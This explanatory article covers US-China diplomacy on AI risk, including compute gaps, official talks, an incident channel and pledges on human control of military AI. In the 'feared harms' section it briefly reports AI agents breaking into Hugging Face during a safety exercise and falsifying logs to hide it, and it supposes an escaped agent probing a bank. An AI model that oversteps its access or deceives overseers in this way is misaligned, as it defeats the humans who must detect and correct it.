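# Proposals for a US-China pause or diplomatic track on AI safety, and the attempts to broker one

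## Background: the two countries, the technology and the forms of talks

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners have urged the two governments to discuss the dangers of these systems, agree on limits, or jointly halt part of their development. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a line for warning each other of dangerous incidents. In November, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has agreed to slow or stop AI development. Some people who want the governments to go further have looked for an outside broker, above all the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church.

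The term "superintelligence" causes confusion because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, while researchers use it more narrowly, for AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all mental work. The US therefore calls the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

### Frontier AI, chips and training compute

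Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Many can now also run as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The frontier moves quickly. GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring. It scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.

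An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into a prediction. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the prediction better, repeating this over trillions of fragments. In a later phase, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and the program reinforces whatever led to good answers. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they discover much of what a model can do only by testing it, which is one reason testing keeps coming up between the two governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected them to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China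 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This adjusting takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leading AI chip of 2023, from the US company Nvidia, could do about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so a single chip running at full speed would have needed more than 600 years. Developers instead run many thousands of chips in parallel in data centres for weeks or months. Many schemes for limiting AI start with chips because they are physical objects made by a few companies.

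More compute has generally meant better models, and China has much less of it than the United States. In 2025 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which favours more caution about AI, estimates in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, help keep this gap large. China makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI considers their software unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

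A model's capability also depends on the methods used to build it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's total. Yet it scores 148 on the index, 22 points above GPT-4 and about level with Grok 4, a US model from July 2025. Epoch's compute estimate for Grok 4, which it marks as speculative, is more than 80 times as high as the one for Kimi K2.5. Methods improve, and latecomers can copy what worked for others, so a fixed ceiling on training compute would let through stronger models every year.

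The last technical distinction is between closed and open weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Most of the leading US models are closed, while most of China's leading companies publish the weights of their best models. Publishing weights helps researchers and firms that want to keep their data in-house, but it cannot be undone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and that the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model.

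### Why two countries, and how far apart they are

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The models near the top of Epoch's tables come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. The basic reason proposals centre on Washington and Beijing is that Chinese companies would be the first to catch up if US companies paused alone.

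Estimates of the gap vary with what the evaluators measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. This comparison is only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States, though a fairly good one while the strongest open models are Chinese.

AISI's estimate, from July 2026, covers only cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks of graded difficulty and on simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing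 conclusions about other abilities from these results.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar numbers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched a US model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. An earlier CAISI evaluation had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

Some accounts suggest a much smaller gap. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the US lead, citing its top result in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But a week later, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the model was well behind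 the strongest US models at cyberattacks. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. In 41 exercises in attacking browser software, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

Chinese state media prefer to express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That could still be consistent with a lag of several months, since Epoch's eight-point gap represented four months of progress but was only about 5 percent of the leading score of 158.

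The latest figures mostly put the lag at half a year or slightly more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that open-weight models lag by six to seven months on cyber tasks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, puts China six to seven months behind overall, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not closely follow US ones. They do this partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The gap could grow to as much as nine months as US companies guard against distillation and Washington closes off the rental of chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

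A month or two either way matters because many Americans treat the lead as the time available for caution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

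### The feared harms

Three dangers recur in the proposals. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues an aim its developers did not intend and evades their efforts to stop it. A mild form of this happened in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US international broadcaster. The second is an AI-aided attack by a third party, such as a criminal gang that downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital. The third is military escalation, in which an AI system acts faster than its commanders can follow, or misleads them, and the other country mistakes the result for a deliberate attack.

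### From talks to a pause

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official talks, or Track 1, government representatives speak for their states. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scientists, company staff or former officials, who cannot bind their governments. If serving officials also attend, the meeting is Track 1.5.

What the two countries might agree on ranges from very cheap to very costly, and governments are free to skip steps.

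Talks require the least from each government. For example, officials could meet in Singapore for two days, explain how each side checks whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and set a date for the next meeting, without either side giving anything up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation of this sort, about how each country sees the risks, was the most realistic short-term goal for the new dialogue.

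A pledge is a promise about one's own conduct. For example, both presidents might declare that no unmanned submarine will fire a torpedo without an officer's order. Each navy would rewrite its manuals, but neither would let the other inspect its submarines. The military agreement of November 2026 is a real pledge. According to Bessent, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

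An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns or questions the other about a dangerous AI event. It requires the governments to start sharing information they might rather hide. For example, if an AI agent being tested at a company in Hangzhou escaped and began probing a bank in Ohio, a duty officer in Beijing could call Washington, explain that it was an accident and list the addresses to block. But Beijing could do this only if someone in Hangzhou had already reported the escape. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for passing that information to each other.

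Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. For instance, two governments might let companies increase the compute of their largest training runs by only half each year, when the companies had planned to triple it. ChinaTalk does not count delaying the release of finished models as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before, whereas limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would slow that growth.

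The most demanding arrangement is a pause, an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. For example, both countries might ban any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about double Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4, for eighteen months. People could still use existing models, and companies could still train smaller ones. But the companies would forgo their next generation of large models, and each government would want proof that its rival's companies had done the same, perhaps by sending inspectors to count chips in the other's data centres. Such checking is called verification.

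### The main meetings, November 2023 to December 2026

Trump and Xi had planned four meetings for 2026. The third took place in Shenzhen, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the date as 19 November. The fourth is due at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) reports that the summit opens on 14 December at a resort that Trump's family owns.

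| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | President Joe Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the first government talks devoted to AI |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi meet, mainly on trade |
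| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi hold their first summit of the year |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions |
| 14–15 December 2026 | Miami | G20 summit, with a fourth Trump–Xi meeting due |

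## Official US-China talks on AI risk since 2023

The United States and China have held two official rounds of talks on AI since 2023, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in the United States in September 2026. They promised another for November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. Talks count as official here if someone with authority ordered them, both governments accepted the agenda, and each sent participants who understood the subject and could speak for their government. The talks should also produce something, such as a joint text, a working contact or at least a date for the next meeting. A conversation about AI between the two presidents does not necessarily meet these conditions.

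### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first talks when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, at a British summit on AI safety, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. AI was a small part of the Woodside meeting, which was meant to steady a bad relationship. The presidents also restored contacts between their armed forces, which Beijing had cut in 2022, and agreed to work together against the fentanyl trade. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the governments, and Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results.

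Neither government named a lead official, set a schedule or listed questions to settle. That made the mandate easy to accept, but officials took six months to arrange a meeting. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to aim to hold it that spring.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator. The American leaders were technology specialists, while Yang usually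 handled relations with the United States as a whole, so Beijing seems to have seen the meeting more as diplomacy than as a technical exchange.

Both sides explained how they managed the risks of AI. The Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against US restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for international rules on AI.

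The delegations in Geneva issued no joint text. US officials had told reporters beforehand that they didn't expect one and that their technology controls were not open to negotiation. Since those controls were China's main grievance, the Chinese delegation had little to gain by signing anything. Each government published a short account calling the talks constructive. Although both countries' leaders had mandated the talks, the delegations shared only part of an agenda and reached no agreement, even on a date for a second round.

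When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese account of his meeting with Wang Yi mentioned holding a second round of AI talks at a suitable time. That round never happened, probably because the dispute over chips was unresolved and, with a US election in November, Biden's officials had only months left to keep any promise they made. Even so, Biden and Xi again affirmed the need to address the risks of AI when they met in Lima that November, alongside their statement on nuclear weapons.

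### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In the same months, the two governments did agree on texts about AI at the UN General Assembly, where agreement required less of them. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, with China among the more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, which the United States supported, on helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. Both passed without a vote.

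The drafts reflect each government's priorities. Washington put the safety of AI systems first and asked states to refrain from using AI in ways that break human rights law. Beijing stressed closing the gap between rich and poor countries and called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, language it also uses against export controls. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military AI. They also did nothing to keep the bilateral talks going, because the General Assembly cannot make two members meet.

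### The lapse, and the summits in Busan and Beijing

The Geneva track lapsed without a formal ending. The officials who had run the American side left when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. American officials would have had little left to present under the old agenda, because the new administration aimed to remove obstacles for US companies.

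Tariffs then dominated the relationship. From May 2025, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met repeatedly in European and Asian cities to negotiate a trade truce. Their meetings became the only regular high-level channel between the two governments. They did not cover AI safety at first, but the two sides later used them to discuss AI.

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, mainly to confirm that truce. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, which also included illegal migration, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's summary dealt with rare earths, soybeans and fentanyl. Xi's mention of AI gave officials nothing to carry out, and no talks on AI followed.

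The Beijing summit of May 2026 did not immediately restart official talks on AI either, and the two governments held their next official exchange on the subject four months later. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, the most valuable company in the AI chip trade, attended both the Beijing summit and the September summit in Washington, according to The Straits Times. At the time of both summits, the two governments had no dedicated forum on AI risk.

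### Trade negotiators take up AI

Bessent and He Lifeng raised AI at their eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September 2026. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva two years earlier. The agenda also included tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce the two sides reached in Kuala Lumpur in 2025.

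US officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Bessent announced after the talks that the two sides would set up a formal dialogue with an emergency line, in the hope of reaching a shared view of major risks such as runaway agents. He added that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). He described the weekend's talks as "very successful" in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

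The officials in charge were far more senior than those at Geneva. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary can get a decision from their presidents within days, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. However, neither man is a specialist in AI, and it is unclear how many specialists they brought. AI is now part of trade talks that both governments need and keep attending, which was never true of the Geneva track. But a dispute over soybeans or chips could now delay discussion of runaway AI agents.

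A person involved on the Chinese side said the two countries had put off specific questions until November because they had so little time that weekend, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian).

### The September summit and its two texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he told Trump that the two sides could "continue AI dialogue" and guard together against the misuse of AI. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on the 25th, and the Chinese State Council published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The passages differ in places, but they are so alike that the two governments must have worked from a common draft.

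| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Standing | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

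The only open disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had used the term at the United Nations earlier that month. But the State Council used "AI" throughout its passage, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the news agency's first bulletin on the agreement. Either Xi agreed to the term and his government then didn't use it, or the White House treated a courtesy from Xi as agreement.

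The disagreement over the term is probably harmless for now. Under the researchers' narrower meaning, the dialogue would not cover a present-day agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but both governments seem to mean all kinds of AI. Lawyers would still have to agree on one term before the two sides could sign a joint document about incidents.

The difference between "by November" and "in November" affects how to judge what came next, though it looks like a translator's choice. An American official could count any exchange up to the end of November as meeting the promise, including a conversation between the presidents. China's wording suggests a meeting of officials, and Xinhua's phrase "next round" suggests this more strongly.

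Both texts have little substance. Exchanging views on risks and benefits commits neither government to a rule, a test or a limit, and the governments did not name the dialogue's members or say how often it should meet after November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Even so, in a week Bessent and He agreed in writing to a standing forum, a channel and a next meeting in November, which was more than the Geneva delegations got in writing in the eight months before Biden left office.

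### Different ideas of the agenda

Officials soon described different aims for the forum. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. On that view, the two governments may share information but should not let their talks become an institution with powers over American companies.

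China spoke more warmly of the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges.

The most detailed Chinese agenda comes from 玉渊谭天, an account that claimed to have spoken with people close to the talks but is not an official channel for policy. It set out three tasks for November. It said the two governments should agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, because they can't coordinate on a "major risk" that they define differently. They should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Finally, they should place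 AI governance in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

Washington could accept the first two tasks without changing its position much. Bessent's aim of a shared view of major risks is close to the grading exercise, although penalties for failing to report would go well beyond anything the US side has publicly offered. Kratsios's objection applies to the wider framework. China also argued for a wider framework in Geneva, when it asked for a leading role for the United Nations, so this disagreement has persisted through changes of president, negotiators and format.

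Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. He presented it as a way to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Besides exchanging testing methods, he expected the two sides to share practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

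Testing methods are a sensible place to begin, because a government can describe how it checks a model for dangerous abilities without revealing how to build one. But exchanging methods does not require companies to use them. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri addressed this gap by proposing that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The dialogue would then turn to regulation, which Trump had so far resisted. At the September summit, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

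Some analysts think that same lead made the talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more room to approve discussions. If he is right, a Chinese model that matched the American ones could end the talks. Chan also thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

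### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump spoke about regulation several times around the Shenzhen summit, and his remarks are hard to reconcile. On 19 November, before he met Xi, he told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added, "So we oppose any form of globalist regulation", and promised not to let anyone "control and stifle" the technology, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Euronews contrasted the two leaders' positions that morning in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

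Trump was more open after the meeting. He told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that they would work on reasonable ones together, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day, at the White House, he announced that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and added that "whoever wins SI wins". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, has the fullest report of these remarks. A Bloomberg story in Mint also mentions the Fox interview and Trump's claim that both leaders want regulations.

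The statements are consistent if Trump objects to worldwide bodies but accepts modest arrangements between two governments. Kratsios made much the same distinction in September. But Trump did not name any rule that he and Xi had discussed, and his condition about trillions of dollars would exclude almost anything that slowed the leading companies. The "joint guardrails" may be only the understanding about human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described on the same day.

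Xi's public statements were general. He told the APEC leaders on 18 November that they should "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and artificial intelligence". He was somewhat more specific with Trump, saying the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff. In the summer he had been more detailed, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi's language therefore leaves more room for regulation than Trump's, but China's public account of their meeting contained no proposal for a rule either.

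Reporters had expected the presidents to work out details of the incident channel that day. In his television interview on 20 November, as several outlets reported it, Bessent discussed military decisions, the race with China and chip exports, but said nothing new about the channel. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding.

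### The round due in November

The presidents' conversation on 19 November was probably not the promised round of the AI dialogue, because five days later Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article written before the event and published on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. It reported that the two teams had been preparing the agenda, participants and topics in person and online, still within the trade consultations. It named He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the September round but named no one for the new one.

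That date comes from a single article. There seems to be no published list of attendees and no public confirmation from either government that officials met on the 27th. The two governments may have met quietly, postponed the round, or decided that the contacts around the Shenzhen summit were enough. A quiet meeting would be somewhat surprising, because both governments had publicized the September talks within days, and Bessent had used part of a public speech to raise expectations for the next step.

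A working round with technical staff would be the first evidence that the new forum can function when there is no presidential visit to prepare for. The September exchange came days before a state visit, when both sides needed results to announce. The Geneva track failed when officials had to arrange another meeting without their presidents pushing them.

### Agreed, announced and carried out

Both governments have agreed in writing to have a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to set up a channel for incidents, and to hold the next exchange in or before November 2026. They set no deadline for the channel.

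Several other items rest on one side's announcements. Only American officials have described the exchange of testing methods, only Trump has spoken of joint guardrails and regulations, and only the White House has claimed that Xi accepted the name "super intelligence." The understanding on military decisions has a little more support because Xi's reported remark about human control is consistent with it, but no published Chinese statement matches Bessent's much more specific version.

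The governments have demonstrably carried out less. Officials met in Geneva in 2024 and again as part of the trade talks in September 2026. Neither government has shown publicly that the incident channel is working, and the November round remains unconfirmed. Trump and Xi have their next chance to report progress at the G20 summit in Miami.

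## Pledges to keep humans in control of weapons

The United States and China have made two pledges about AI and weapons, neither of which provides for inspections or sets a penalty for breaking it. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that affirmation. In Shenzhen two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions more generally.

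### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the same statement in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The statement doesn't mention AI, but it appears in a passage about AI in both accounts.

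The American readout added that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout left this out, but a spokesperson published a longer account later the same morning, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included it. The omission was therefore probably a matter of editing.

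The United States had already promised more than this on its own. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the systems a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way. Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

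China followed about two years later but agreed to less. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the White House had disclosed that China refused to limit nuclear decisions to humans. In September 2024, China also declined to endorse an international declaration with similar language. Nine weeks later, Xi agreed to the Lima sentence. According to the US Institute of Peace (USIP), this was the first time China had made such a statement.

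Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China's position had moved. He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", and let them draw their own conclusions, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). One plausible reason China agreed is that the sentence was easy to accept, since it dealt only with the final decision and did not require China to sign a document that other countries had drafted.

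### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent worded the newer pledge in several ways on CNBC on 20 November 2026. He said humans should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI must not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported.

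These versions differ greatly in scope. "Any military decisions" would include routine ones, such as which truck to repair first, while a rule about major actions would leave most of an army's daily decisions open to automation. Bessent did not say what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

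Xi's remark to Trump in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control, which Rediff took from Xinhua, is much vaguer. A longer summary of the Chinese readout, in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, adds a call for closer communication and coordination but doesn't mention weapons. Xi had also used almost the same words at the White House eight weeks earlier, when he said that AI development should always be "under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development under human control’*. The Shenzhen remark is therefore weak evidence that he agreed to anything new about the armed forces.

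The written statements omit the agreement, as VOA reported, although a joint declaration issued on the day of the meeting was an obvious place for it. In that declaration, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without saying when, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text, which the Greek news site Newsbomb published, does not mention AI. If the declaration had repeated the Lima sentence, Russia would have endorsed it too.

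A Chinese spokesperson supplied the missing sentence within hours of the Lima meeting, but no Chinese official seems to have done the same after Shenzhen. Perhaps the presidents discussed the subject, neither objected, and Bessent described this as an agreement.

### What "human control" means

Military planners usually describe human control by what a machine can do alone. With a human "in the loop", a weapon cannot fire until someone approves. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. These labels don't cover whether the person overseeing a weapon knows enough to judge when it should not fire.

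Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", a weaker standard than the "control" Biden and Xi spoke of in Lima. An officer who launches a drone and learns only afterward which target it selected and bombed was involved in the attack but did not control it. The states that met in Seoul in 2024 called for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). That wording leaves each army to decide what is appropriate.

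### Testing the wording on hard cases

In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but their decision would have met Bessent's standard because humans were involved. The Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, also does not require that people have enough time to assess a recommendation before approving it. A president who approves a recommended nuclear strike after a five-minute briefing still controls the decision, in the sense that he could have refused.

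Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He added that China's military wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Acting faster leaves officers less time to question what the software recommends.

The Patriot air-defence system can fire automatically, which helps when many missiles arrive at once. The Lima statement does not restrict this. If Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved in "any military decisions", both countries were in breach from the first day, because both operate defences that can fire without waiting for approval. In a 2023 directive, the Pentagon exempted some supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it required for other autonomous weapons. The presidents therefore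 more likely meant only major actions, which would not usually include shooting down a missile. But if an interceptor near Taiwan mistook a Chinese airliner for a missile and shot it down, that could start a war.

Suppose an officer releases an AI agent into another country's electricity network in January, and in March the agent decides on its own to cut power to a city. The Lima statement does not cover this. The pledge as Bessent worded it might allow the operation because a human was involved in launching it, even though no human chose the city or the date. A government could also argue that the operation wasn't military, since civilian intelligence agencies carry out many such intrusions.

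**Software that warns of a nuclear attack.** In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. The Lima statement would require a human in Petrov's chain of command to make the final decision, but it does not limit the software that shapes that decision. If an AI system combined satellite and radar data into a single estimate that an attack was 97 percent certain, an officer would have less to check the estimate against. The US promise of 2022 covers such systems because it includes actions that inform a president's decision. Bessent's version would cover a nuclear strike as a major military action, but a president who ordered one on bad information would still satisfy its requirement that a human be involved.

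### What the two countries signed and voted for

The two governments have been more reluctant to accept limits on military AI in larger forums, mainly the United Nations and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The REAIM declarations and the UN resolutions are not legally binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
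| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China turned down the Seoul declaration nine weeks before Lima. The states that endorsed it agreed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, in Fortune's (2024) shortened quotation. China had accepted a more modest declaration the year before, according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

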